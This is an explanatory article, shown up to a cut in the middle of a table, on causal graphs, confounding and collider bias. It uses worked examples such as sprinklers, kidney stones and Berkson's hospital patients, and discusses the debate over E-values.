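# Confounders and colliders: how they produce misleading correlations, and why people and language models get them wrong

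## What are causal graphs, and how does association travel through them?

Two variables are correlated, or associated, when knowing the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. People usually care about a correlation because they hope it means that changing one variable would change the other. But two variables can be correlated even if neither affects the other, either because they share a cause or because of how someone chose the cases to study.

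In a seaside town, ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together over the year. Hot weather leads people both to buy ice cream and to go into the water, which is enough to produce the correlation even though ice cream doesn't cause drowning. Among days of the same temperature, the correlation should largely disappear. Hot weather is a confounder here, which roughly means a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome.

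Suppose a hospital admits people with broken legs and people with pneumonia, and the two conditions are unrelated in the town as a whole. Among the hospital's patients, they will be negatively correlated. A patient without a broken leg must have been admitted for some other reason, and pneumonia is one of the likelier ones, so pneumonia is more common among patients without a broken leg than among those with one. Admission is a collider, a common effect of the two conditions, and the correlation comes from looking only at people who were admitted. Epidemiologists call the hospital version Berkson's bias and have recognised it for decades, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for health researchers.

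You can condition on a variable by looking only at cases with a given value of it, splitting the data into groups by it, or adding it to a regression. Conditioning on temperature removes a misleading correlation, while conditioning on hospital admission creates one. So "control for everything you have measured" can't be right as a general policy. The effect of conditioning depends on which way the causal influence runs, and a causal graph is a diagram that shows these directions.

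### Observing a value and setting it

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to take a certain value. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability Y would have if someone intervened to set X to that value. Drownings are more likely on days with high ice cream sales, so P(drowning | sales) varies with sales. But nobody would expect more drownings if the council gave ice cream away in January, so P(drowning | do(sales)) stays constant.

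Setting a variable, or intervening on it, means overriding whatever normally determines its value while leaving every other process alone. A randomised trial aims to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes the drug, but in the trial a coin flip decides, so neither has any influence.

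The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who has just turned the sprinkler on can infer neither.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Cut the year into a dry half and a wet half. In the dry half it rains on 10% of days and a seasonal timer runs the sprinkler on 80% of them, chosen without regard to the weather. In the wet half it rains on 60% of days and the sprinkler runs on 20%. Of all the days with the sprinkler on, 80% then fall in the dry half, so

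P(rain | sprinkler on) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

The same sum for days with the sprinkler off gives 0.50. An observer who took these figures at face value might conclude that sprinklers ward off rain. Suppose instead that someone rewires the sprinkler to run every day. Half of those days fall in each half of the year, and

P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

Disconnecting the sprinkler for the whole year also gives 0.35, so the observed gap of 30 percentage points came entirely from the season. An observed value of X is evidence about the causes of X, which may also affect Y by other routes. That evidence is absent when someone sets X, so only P(Y | do(X)) describes what would happen to Y if we changed X.

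More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Pearl stresses that even a complete joint distribution (the probability of every combination of values) does not determine what an intervention would do. The same correlation between X and Y could arise because X affects Y, because Y affects X, or because something else affects both. Setting X would change Y only in the first case, so predicting the effect of an intervention also requires an assumption about causes.

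### What the graph contains

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A affects B directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "directly" is relative to the variables in the graph, so adding a variable that carries the influence from A to B may replace the single arrow with two. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows for one of almost any size. By the usual convention, omitting the mark for a hidden common cause of two variables is also a claim that there is none.

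The arrows may not form a loop, which is why the technical name is directed acyclic graph, or DAG. If poor sleep causes stress and stress causes poor sleep, the graph can show this with separate nodes for Monday's sleep, Tuesday's stress and Tuesday night's sleep. Igelström and colleagues recommend this approach for all kinds of feedback. They also describe a causal graph as a theory about mechanisms. Two research teams with the same question can reasonably draw different graphs.

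Pearl's sprinkler belongs to a graph of five variables, with these arrows:

- Season → Rain and Season → Sprinkler
- Rain → Wet pavement and Sprinkler → Wet pavement
- Wet pavement → Slippery pavement

The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and everything reachable from it by following arrows forwards is a descendant. Given the graph, the joint distribution breaks into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents:

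P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

We can also use this product to define do(sprinkler on) precisely. We remove the arrow from Season to Sprinkler, drop the factor P(sprinkler | season), and set the sprinkler to "on" in the remaining factors, which otherwise stay the same. Keeping them the same assumes that one mechanism can change without disturbing the others, which Pearl calls autonomy. For example, turning the sprinkler on by hand does not change how rain wets the pavement.

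### Chain, fork and collider

A path is any sequence of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. When a path runs from A through a variable M to B, the arrows at M can form only three patterns.

In a chain, A affects M and M affects B. M is a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, rain wets the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery, so rain predicts slipperiness. Among days when the pavement is wet, however, rain and slipperiness are no longer associated, because the pavement is just as slippery if a sprinkler wet it.

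In a fork, arrows run from M to both A and B. Hot weather, for example, increases both ice cream sales and drownings. A and B are associated because they share a cause, and holding that cause fixed removes the association.

In a collider, both arrows point into M, and conditioning on M creates an association instead of blocking one. Broken legs and pneumonia are unrelated in the town, but they become associated once someone conditions on hospital admission. Learning that one cause was present then usually lowers the probability of the other, because the first already explains the effect. Artificial intelligence researchers call this explaining away. The association can also be positive, depending on how the causes combine.

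| Pattern | Arrows | Before conditioning on M | After conditioning on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → M → B | association passes | association stops |
| Fork | A ← M → B | association passes | association stops |
| Collider | A → M ← B | no association passes | association passes |

The rows for the chain and the fork are identical because conditioning on either a mediator or a confounder can make the correlation between A and B vanish. If the variable is a confounder, that correlation was spurious, but if it is a mediator, the correlation was the effect the researcher wanted to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the pattern of dependence among three variables cannot distinguish A → M → B from its reverse or from the fork, whereas a collider produces a pattern that no other graph without hidden common causes shares.

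### The d-separation rule

Real graphs have many paths, most of them longer than two arrows. The rule for combining the three patterns is d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". Take two variables X and Y, and a set Z of other variables to condition on, which may be empty. Z blocks a path between X and Y if at least one of these holds:

1. The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z.
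2. The path contains a collider, and neither that collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A path is blocked if Z blocks it at any point, and open otherwise. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, since a single open path is enough to let association through.

A variable is a collider only relative to a particular path. In the pavement graph, Wet is a collider on the path from Rain to Sprinkler but the middle of a chain on the path from Rain to Slippery, so conditioning on Wet opens the first path and closes the second.

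Two paths connect Rain and Sprinkler, one through their common cause and the other through their common effect. Applying the rule gives these results:

| Conditioning on | Rain ← Season → Sprinkler | Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler | Rain and Sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | open | blocked | associated |
| Season | blocked | blocked | independent |
| Season and Wet | blocked | open | associated |
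| Season and Slippery | blocked | open | associated |

The bottom row surprises most people, because Slippery does not lie on either path. An example with invented numbers shows why conditioning on it still matters. Suppose we look only at the dry half of the year, which means conditioning on Season, and that the pavement is wet exactly when it rained or the sprinkler ran. Over all these days, the chance of rain is 10% whether or not the sprinkler ran. Among days with wet pavement, it is still 10% if the sprinkler ran but 100% if it did not. Now suppose nobody recorded wetness, only slipperiness, and that the pavement is slippery on 90% of wet days and, because of fallen leaves, on 10% of the others. Among slippery days, the chance of rain is 10% if the sprinkler ran and 50% if it did not. Conditioning on slipperiness has a weaker effect than conditioning on wetness because slipperiness is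 an imperfect sign of wetness.

Verma and Pearl, in *Causal Networks* (1988, posted online in 2013), proved that the rule produces only valid statements of independence: if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent conditional on Z in every distribution that fits the graph, whatever the strengths of the arrows. Later results showed that if Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent conditional on Z in almost all such distributions. The theorem is for graphs without loops. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) gives a counterpart for graphs with loops.

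The rule therefore gives predictions before any data are collected. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, uses it to identify which coefficients in a regression must be zero. In a linear version of the pavement example, a regression of slipperiness on wetness, rain and sprinkler use should give coefficients of zero for rain and sprinkler use, because wetness blocks every path from them to slipperiness. If the estimates are clearly not zero, something in the graph is wrong.

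### The assumptions that link graph to data

Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once we condition on its direct causes. This lets us infer that two variables are independent when every path between them is blocked. To infer that they are associated when a path is open, we need faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies for the graph.

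Pearl derives the Markov condition from two assumptions: the graph includes every variable that causes two or more others in it, and two variables are dependent only if one causes the other or they share a cause. The condition can fail when a common cause is measured coarsely. A researcher who records temperature only as "hot" or "not hot" will still find ice cream sales and drownings correlated among the hot days, because some hot days are hotter than others. It also fails for variables that overlap by definition, such as a pupil's combined marks in maths and physics and in physics and chemistry. Philosophers dispute whether it must hold in systems that are truly indeterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good argument for accepting it elsewhere, which is that randomised trials already depend on it. Randomisation removes every arrow into the treatment. If treatment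 and recovery could still be correlated when neither affected the other, a correlation between them in a trial would not show that the treatment worked.

Faithfulness fails when effects along different paths cancel. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points directly and raises it by 6 points through a side effect. The drug and blood pressure are then uncorrelated, though two open paths connect them. Pearl argues that such cancellation requires precise tuning and is therefore unlikely in practice. For linear systems, it has been proved that only a vanishingly small share of the possible parameter values produce it. This argument is persuasive when nothing pushes the parameters toward cancellation, but less so for systems that exist to cancel disturbances. A good thermostat leaves indoor temperature almost uncorrelated with the weather, and the body has many similar regulating mechanisms.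 Faithfulness is best treated as a working preference for graphs whose structure implies an observed independence over graphs that allow it only for particular parameter values.

### Origins

The American geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis, the ancestor of these methods, in 1918. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) describes how he studied the extent to which heredity and environment account for the coat patterns of guinea pigs, a problem he took up in 1920. Wright saw that a correlation "gives merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence", and wanted to separate the contributions of those paths. He drew the assumed causes as arrows and gave each arrow a coefficient. He then multiplied the coefficients along each path connecting two variables, and set the sum of these products equal to the observed correlation. In a randomly mating group, Wright attributed 42.2%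 of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities of development, which left almost nothing for the shared environment.

In 1934 Wright stated which paths count towards the sum. One may trace back along the arrows and then forward, "but never forward and then back". A path that goes forward and then back passes through a collider, so his rule already gave the half of the table of patterns that covers correlations before conditioning. The effect of conditioning on a collider came into the graphs later.

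Few statisticians adopted the method. Karl Pearson, who dominated the field, held that causation was only the limiting case of perfect correlation. Henry Niles, who shared this view, claimed in 1922 that Wright's method gave impossible values, but he had drawn the diagrams without their arrowheads. Dong thinks Pearson's school was only partly to blame, because the diagrams had no rigorous mathematics behind them at the time and most scientists still thought of a cause as something that fully determines its effect. Path analysis eventually became established in economics, sociology and psychology, as Geiger and Pearl recount in *On the Logic of Causal Models* (1988, posted online in 2013).

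The modern graphs came out of artificial intelligence. In the early 1980s researchers wanted programs that could infer explanations from uncertain evidence, such as symptoms, and a graph let them store a few local probabilities instead of one enormous table. Pearl (1985) coined the name in *Bayesian Networks*, and d-separation followed within a few years. At that stage arrows could be just a convenient way to encode which variables were independent of each other. The causal interpretation took over in the 1990s, with *Causation, Prediction, and Search* by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines in 1993 and Pearl's *Causality* in 2000. Pearl has since admitted that he was as guilty as other statisticians of treating conditional independence as central, and he now regards people's judgements of independence as by-products of their beliefs about causes.

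## How does a common cause make two things correlate?

The two effects in a fork correlate because part of the variation in each comes from the same place. A small model shows how this works. Let U be the common cause, and let

X = U + noise

Y = U + other noise,

where U and the two noise terms are independent of one another and each has a variance of 1. X does not appear in the equation for Y, so setting X would leave Y unchanged. The variances of independent terms add up, so X and Y each have a variance of 2. Their covariance comes entirely from U, the only term they share, so it equals 1. The correlation is therefore

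1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5.

Among cases with the same value of U, only the noise terms still vary. They are independent, so the correlation there is zero.

Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.5, the covariance divided by the variance of X. This slope correctly predicts Y from an observed value of X, but setting X has no effect on Y.

Researchers can rarely hold U exactly fixed, because they usually have only an imperfect measure of it. Call that measure W. The statistician Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a formula for the correlation that remains after conditioning on W, when all the variables follow a joint normal distribution:

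(r_XY − r_XW × r_YW) / √((1 − r_XW²)(1 − r_YW²)).

Suppose W = U + noise, where the noise again has a variance of 1. W then has a correlation of 0.5 with both X and Y, and the formula gives (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.33. Adjusting for W removes only a third of the spurious correlation. Igelström and colleagues use the term "residual confounding" for the bias that remains after adjustment, whether researchers failed to measure a variable or measured or modelled it badly.

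### Omitted-variable bias

Now suppose that X does affect Y:

Y = βX + γU + noise.

Here β is the effect of X and γ is the effect of U. If a researcher leaves U out and regresses Y on X alone, the slope will be

estimated slope = β + γδ,

where δ is the slope from a regression of U on X. To derive this, take the covariance of X with each side of the equation for Y and divide by the variance of X. Economists call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It is zero if U does not affect Y or has no linear association with X. Otherwise it can have either sign and any size. If X = U + noise as before, δ is 0.5, and different values of γ give very different results:

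| True effect of X (β) | Effect of U on Y (γ) | Estimated slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | an effect appears from nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | the effect looks too large |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | the effect disappears |
| 1 | −4 | −1 | the effect reverses |

In the third row, the effect of X and the bias cancel exactly, which is a failure of faithfulness.

Ding's textbook contains a real example of a reversal. A regression of people's earnings on whether they had taken part in a job-training programme gives a coefficient of −8,506 dollars, as if the training had lowered their earnings. With ten background variables in the regression, the coefficient becomes +1,068 dollars. The trainees probably had poor earnings prospects to begin with, so the first regression mostly compared poorer people with richer ones. The second coefficient has a standard error of 554 dollars, so the data are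 just about compatible with no effect. That coefficient is also unbiased only if the ten variables capture all the relevant differences between the groups.

### Simpson's paradox

When a third variable defines a few groups, a reversal can look like a contradiction. In 1986 Charig and colleagues published success rates for two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery (A) and a procedure using a small puncture (B). *A First Course in Causal Inference* breaks them down by the size of the stones:

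| | Open surgery (A) | Small puncture (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the puncture for small stones and for large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, or the Yule–Simpson paradox. It happened because large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 75% of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, compared with 23% of those who had the puncture. Each treatment's overall success rate is an average of its rates for small and large stones, weighted by the share of its patients who had each size, so open surgery's average gives more weight to the harder cases.

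A fair comparison uses the same weights for both treatments. The adjustment formula does this by weighting each group's success rate by that group's share of all patients:

P(success | do(A)) = P(success | A, small) × P(small) + P(success | A, large) × P(large).

Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so

- for A, 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833
- for B, 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779.

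The adjusted rates are about 83% for A and 78% for B. By coincidence, these are almost the same as the raw rates with the treatments swapped. The 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points, so the data are only weak evidence that open surgery works better, but much stronger evidence that the raw comparison was unfair. The adjusted rates are also reliable only if stone size was the only confounder, and surgeons may well have considered a patient's age or general health too.

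Ding also shows that causal effects cannot reverse in this way. The average effect in a population is the average of the effects in its subgroups, weighted by their sizes. If a treatment helps both people with small stones and people with large stones, it must help on average. The paradox arises only when someone interprets the raw difference as a causal effect.

This argument assumes that the treatment does not change which subgroup a patient belongs to, which is true here because surgery cannot affect how large a stone was beforehand. But the same numbers could come from a trial in which a coin flip decided who got which treatment and the rows of the table were "no infection after treatment" and "infection after treatment". Treatment A would then have caused infections in 75% of patients, compared with 23% for B. Adjusting for infection would remove the harm A did through those infections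 from the comparison. The raw success rates, 78% for A and 83% for B, would be the right ones to use, and B would be the better treatment. Because the numbers are identical in both situations, a researcher has to know whether the third variable affects the treatment or the treatment affects it to choose between the raw and adjusted figures.

The best-known real example of the paradox is of this second kind. In 1975 Bickel and colleagues examined graduate admissions at Berkeley. The six largest departments together admitted 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Within departments the gaps were mostly small, and one department admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. About half the men had applied to the two departments with the highest admission rates, compared with only 7% of the women. An applicant's choice of department cannot affect their sex, so department is a mediator here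 and not a common cause. The overall gap describes how women fared as a group. The gaps within departments are more relevant to whether admissions committees treated women's applications differently, though they would also mislead if a department's male and female applicants differed in qualifications.

### What counts as a confounder

Epidemiologists traditionally defined a confounder as a variable that is associated with the exposure (the supposed cause), is associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure, and does not lie on a causal path from the exposure to the outcome. Researchers can check the first two conditions in their data. But adjusting for a variable that meets all three can still be a mistake.

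Suppose someone wants to know whether a daily vitamin pill prevents colds, and that in fact it has no effect. Anxious people take more vitamins and visit the doctor more. People with weak immune systems also visit the doctor more, and they catch more colds. Anxiety and weak immunity are unrelated. The graph is

Vitamins ← Anxiety → Doctor visits last year ← Weak immunity → Colds.

Doctor visits are associated with both vitamins and colds, and vitamins taken this year cannot affect last year's visits, so doctor visits are a confounder by the traditional definition. But the raw comparison of vitamins and colds was correct, because doctor visits are a collider that blocks the only path between them. Adjusting for doctor visits opens that path. If every variable is the sum of its causes plus noise, and all the independent terms have a variance of 1, the partial correlation is −0.2 when the true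 value is zero, so vitamins seem to prevent colds. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, because the graph looks like an M when the causes are drawn at the top.

In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) used the same graph to reject the traditional definition. They argued that people who talk about confounders assume that adjusting for all of them removes confounding, and that adjusting for any one of them helps in at least some context. They then checked six candidate definitions against these two assumptions.

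| A confounder is a pre-exposure variable that … | Adjusting for all of them is enough | Each one helps in some context |
|---|---|---|
| is associated with exposure and outcome | yes, given faithfulness | no |
| blocks a back-door path | yes | no |
| belongs to every minimal sufficient set | no | yes |
| belongs to some minimal sufficient set | yes | yes |
| reduces bias in some context | no | yes |
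| changes the estimate in some context | no | no |

A back-door path is a path between exposure and outcome that begins with an arrow into the exposure. A set of variables is sufficient if, among people who are alike on all of them, exposure is independent of the outcomes each person would have with and without the exposure. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. VanderWeele and Shpitser recommend the fourth definition, the only one that meets both requirements.

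An example shows how much hangs on the difference between "some" and "every". Suppose that wealthy families pay for tutoring and also choose better schools, and that better schools improve exam results:

Tutoring ← Wealth → School quality → Exam results.

Adjusting for either wealth or school quality blocks the path, so neither variable belongs to every minimal sufficient set. There would therefore be confounding but no confounders under the third definition, while both variables are confounders under the fourth. School quality is a confounder even though it does not affect tutoring, so "common cause" is only a rough description of the term.

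Many applied researchers follow a rule similar to the last definition in the table and drop a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimate by less than 10%. In the vitamin example, this rule would keep doctor visits because adjusting for them changes the estimate a lot, even though the change is in the wrong direction.

Under the recommended definition, whether a variable is a confounder depends on the rest of the graph and on what else is in the analysis, so no test of the variable's own correlations can determine it. The vitamin graph, for example, has no confounders until a researcher adjusts for doctor visits. Anxiety and weak immunity then both become confounders, and adjusting for either one would remove the bias that adjusting for doctor visits introduced.

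### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

A critic can always suggest a common cause that nobody measured. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some people's genes might dispose them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered such objections in their 1959 review, *Smoking and lung cancer*. They worked out how much more common such a gene would have to be among smokers than among nonsmokers to explain the correlation, which they could do without proving that no such gene existed.

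Suppose that smoking has no effect on cancer, and that a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. The risk of cancer is r₁ with the gene and r₀ without it. The risk ratio, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

RR = (r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)) / (r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)).

Without the first r₀ in the top and bottom, this would equal p₁/p₀. Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a ratio greater than 1 brings it closer to 1, so RR cannot be larger than p₁/p₀. Smokers had roughly nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every smoker carried it, at most one in nine non-smokers could carry it.

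Schlesselman later added the matching condition that the gene would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, as Ding and VanderWeele recount in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). Nobody had found a trait like that. The argument is powerful because the association was so large. For a risk ratio of 1.3, both thresholds would be only 1.3, and candidates for the hidden cause would be easy to think of.

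Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them is not enough. Ding and VanderWeele derived a tighter limit that combines the two strengths. Let RR_EU be the largest ratio by which any level of the hidden confounder is more common among exposed people than among unexposed people, and let RR_UD be the largest ratio by which the risk of the outcome differs between levels of the confounder. Confounding can then inflate the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

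B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1).

This holds for any number of hidden confounders of any type. Suppose the observed risk ratio is 2 and a proposed confounder has strengths of 2.2 and 4. Both are above 2, so Cornfield's and Schlesselman's conditions hold, but B is only 1.69, so the confounder cannot account for the whole association.

To summarise the limit in one number, set both strengths equal to E and ask when B equals the observed risk ratio. This gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and the relevant solution is

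E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) named this the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. For a risk ratio of 2, it is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A hidden confounder could explain away the association if it had a risk ratio of 3.41 with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond what the measured variables capture. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The E-value for a risk ratio below 1 is calculated from its inverse.

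In one of their examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as exclusively breastfed babies. The study adjusted for several markers of social status but not for smoking. The E-value is about 7.3 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower confidence limit of 1.8. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, B would be 1.6, and adjusting for smoking would lower the risk ratio to no less than about 2.4.

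E-values can also rank findings differently from p-values. VanderWeele and Ding compared a link between breastfeeding and less childhood leukaemia (p < 0.001, E-value 1.8) with one between breastfeeding and less ovarian cancer in mothers (p = 0.006, E-value 3.4). The first association is less likely to be due to chance, but a weaker confounder could explain it.

### The dispute over E-values

The E-value is calculated only from the risk ratio, so it doesn't show which confounders exist or how common they are. How common a confounder is matters because B describes a worst case. For a risk ratio of 2, a yes-or-no confounder with both strengths at 3.41 explains the whole association only if every exposed person and 29% of unexposed people have it. If 3.4% of exposed people and 1% of unexposed people have it, the strengths are the same, but the confounder produces a risk ratio of only about 1.06.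 VanderWeele and his co-authors acknowledge in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) that the E-value is conservative in this sense, especially when the confounder is rare.

Ioannidis and colleagues worried that a high E-value gives false reassurance, since dozens of modest confounders could add up to a strong one. Greenland had the opposite concern. Adjusting for the measured variables may already remove most of the bias from the hidden ones, in which case a low E-value causes needless alarm. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argued that both worries are justified.

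One study used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to examine whether taking certain anti-inflammatory painkillers was associated with a later psychiatric diagnosis. For the exercise, the researchers assumed that 14 recorded variables were the only confounders, so they could leave out some or all of them and calculate the resulting bias. The risk ratio was 1.24 with none of the 14 in the analysis and 1.15 with all of them, a bias of only 7%. The E-value for 1.24 is 1.79, but the true strengths of the omitted confounders were far higher, at 9.93 for the exposure and 261 for the outcome. They were so high because they compare the most extreme combinations of the 14 variables. Hardly anyone has those combinations, so the bias was small. Anyone who correctly guessed the strengths and applied the formula would have concluded that the true risk ratio could be as low as 0.13.

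Researchers' use of E-values is also a concern. Sjölander and Greenland cite a review by Blum and colleagues of 87 papers containing 516 E-values. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result, and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. Their judgments therefore do not seem to have been based on the size of the E-value.

VanderWeele and Mathur had already responded to that review in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020). They accept that no fixed cut-off separates large E-values from small ones and that, with several unmeasured confounders, even a large one may provide little evidence of causation. They think the E-value is most useful when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when researchers have adjusted for all the known ones. They ask researchers to name the confounders they are worried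 about, to report the E-value for the confidence interval as well, and to compare it with the strength of variables they did measure. They also point out that, of 69 comparison papers in the same review that did not report E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

Sjölander and Greenland agree that the E-value is a useful quick check when researchers suspect a single known confounder, but think this is rare in epidemiology, where lifestyle, social position and genes nearly always matter. They seem to be right about that, and their simulation is hard to dismiss, though it covers only one dataset. The E-value is most convincing in cases like that of 1959, when the association was very large and critics had proposed a specific rival explanation. For the risk ratios below 1.5 that are common in the literature, it mainly confirms that a fairly weak confounder could explain the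 association, without showing whether one exists.

Other methods use more information. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) proposes an exact calculation for yes-or-no variables to replace the worst-case limit. For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett extended the omitted-variable formula in 2020 to produce a "robustness value", the share of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome that hidden confounders would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, applied this to data on 1,461 Americans, in which people with low incomes in 1971 were more likely to have died by 1992. The robustness value was 7.6%. They also found that the estimate would stay above zero even with a hidden confounder three times as strong as sex, which they had measured. This comparison is easier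 to judge than a risk ratio alone, but deciding whether such a strong confounder is missing from the data still takes knowledge of the subject.

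## How does selecting on a common effect make two things correlate?

When researchers leave out a confounder, the correlation they report already exists in the population. Choosing or sorting cases by a collider can create a correlation even when the population has none.

Suppose a factory makes lamps. One lamp in five has a scratched case, one in five has a faulty switch, and the two defects are unrelated. The inspectors record a lamp only if it has at least one defect. A typical batch of 100 lamps looks like this:

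| | Faulty switch | Working switch |
|---|---|---|
| Scratched | 4 | 16 |
| Not scratched | 16 | 64 (never recorded) |

Of the 36 recorded lamps, 20 are scratched, so the probability of a scratch is 0.56. Among recorded lamps with a faulty switch it is 4/20, or 0.2. Among those with a working switch it is 1, because a lamp with a working switch can only be in the records on account of a scratch. For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

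(4 × 0 − 16 × 16) / √(20 × 16 × 20 × 16) = −0.8.

Someone who had only the records might conclude that scratches protect switches. The records do contain this correlation, and next month's will too, however many lamps the factory makes. But handling the cases more carefully would have no effect on the switches.

### Causes that vary by degree

The same thing happens with continuous variables. Let X and Y be independent, and let

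Z = X + Y + noise,

where all three terms on the right have a variance of 1. Z then has a variance of 3 and a correlation of 1/√3 with both X and Y. Putting these values into the formula for partial correlation used earlier for the fork gives

(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

A regression of Y on X and Z gives the same figure, a coefficient of −0.5 for X, even though X has no effect on Y. Z − X equals Y plus noise, and since Y and the noise have equal variance, the best prediction of Y is half of Z − X, or 0.5Z − 0.5X.

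| | Fork: X = U + noise, Y = U + noise | Collider: Z = X + Y + noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Y, ignoring the third variable | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation with the third variable held fixed | 0 | −0.5 |
| Effect of setting X on Y | 0 | 0 |

Without the noise term, the correlation would be −1. *Causal inference*, a review of a primer by Pearl and colleagues, repeats their example of the case without noise. If we know only that X is 3, we learn nothing about Y, but if we also know that X and Y add up to 10, Y has to be 7.

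Selection usually means taking everyone above some threshold, which is a looser form of conditioning than holding Z fixed. If the variables are normally distributed, keeping the half of the population with the highest Z gives a correlation of −0.27 between X and Y, and keeping the top tenth gives −0.38.

### Explaining away

The lamp figures also describe how someone should reason about a single lamp. Being recorded raises the probability that it is scratched from 0.2 to 0.56, and learning that its switch is faulty brings the probability back down to 0.2. Writing A for the scratch, B for the faulty switch and E for being recorded, Bayes' theorem gives

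P(A | E, B) = P(E | A, B) × P(A) / P(E | B) = 1 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.2.

The probability falls back to 0.2 because a faulty switch is always enough to get a lamp recorded. If the inspectors instead notice each defect only 80% of the time, being recorded raises the probability of a scratch to 0.57, and learning that the switch is faulty then lowers it to 0.23. It stays slightly above 0.2 because a lamp with two defects is more likely to be recorded than a lamp with one.

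Learning that one cause is absent has the opposite effect. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the example of a patient who has gum disease despite good control of dental plaque. Bacteria and a faulty immune response are two of the main causes of the disease, so the clinician should strongly suspect the immune response. Explaining away and collider bias therefore involve the same conditional probabilities. A clinician uses them correctly to diagnose a patient with a known disease. The error comes when a researcher who has studied only people with gum disease concludes that good plaque control damages the immune system. (How closely people's own judgements follow this arithmetic is a separate matter.)

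### Berkson's hospital patients

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) is the classic statement of the problem. A fourfold table is a two-by-two table of counts, like the one for the lamps. A laboratory researcher forms the groups before the effects occur, whereas a researcher using hospital records forms them afterwards, when illness has already influenced who is in the records. The two researchers' tables may therefore need different interpretations, even though they look alike.

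One of Berkson's examples concerned diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, rework it with a population of 10 million in which 3% of diabetics and 3% of everyone else have the gallbladder disease. In the hospital sample, 4.9% of diabetics and 3.3% of everyone else have it. The odds ratio (the odds of the disease among diabetics divided by the odds among everyone else) is 1.0 in the population and 1.5 in the hospital sample. This spurious association is positive, unlike the correlation between the lamp defects.

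For three decades the argument remained theoretical. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, quotes a 1974 review which said that the practical importance of the bias had not been established. Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues (1978), in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, then tested it with household interviews. These covered a random sample of the general population and asked about both illnesses and recent stays in hospital, so the researchers could compare everyone with the people a hospital study would have found. Sackett reproduces the counts for two pairs of conditions:

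| | Respiratory disease, and disease of the bones or joints | Allergic or metabolic disease, and fatigue |
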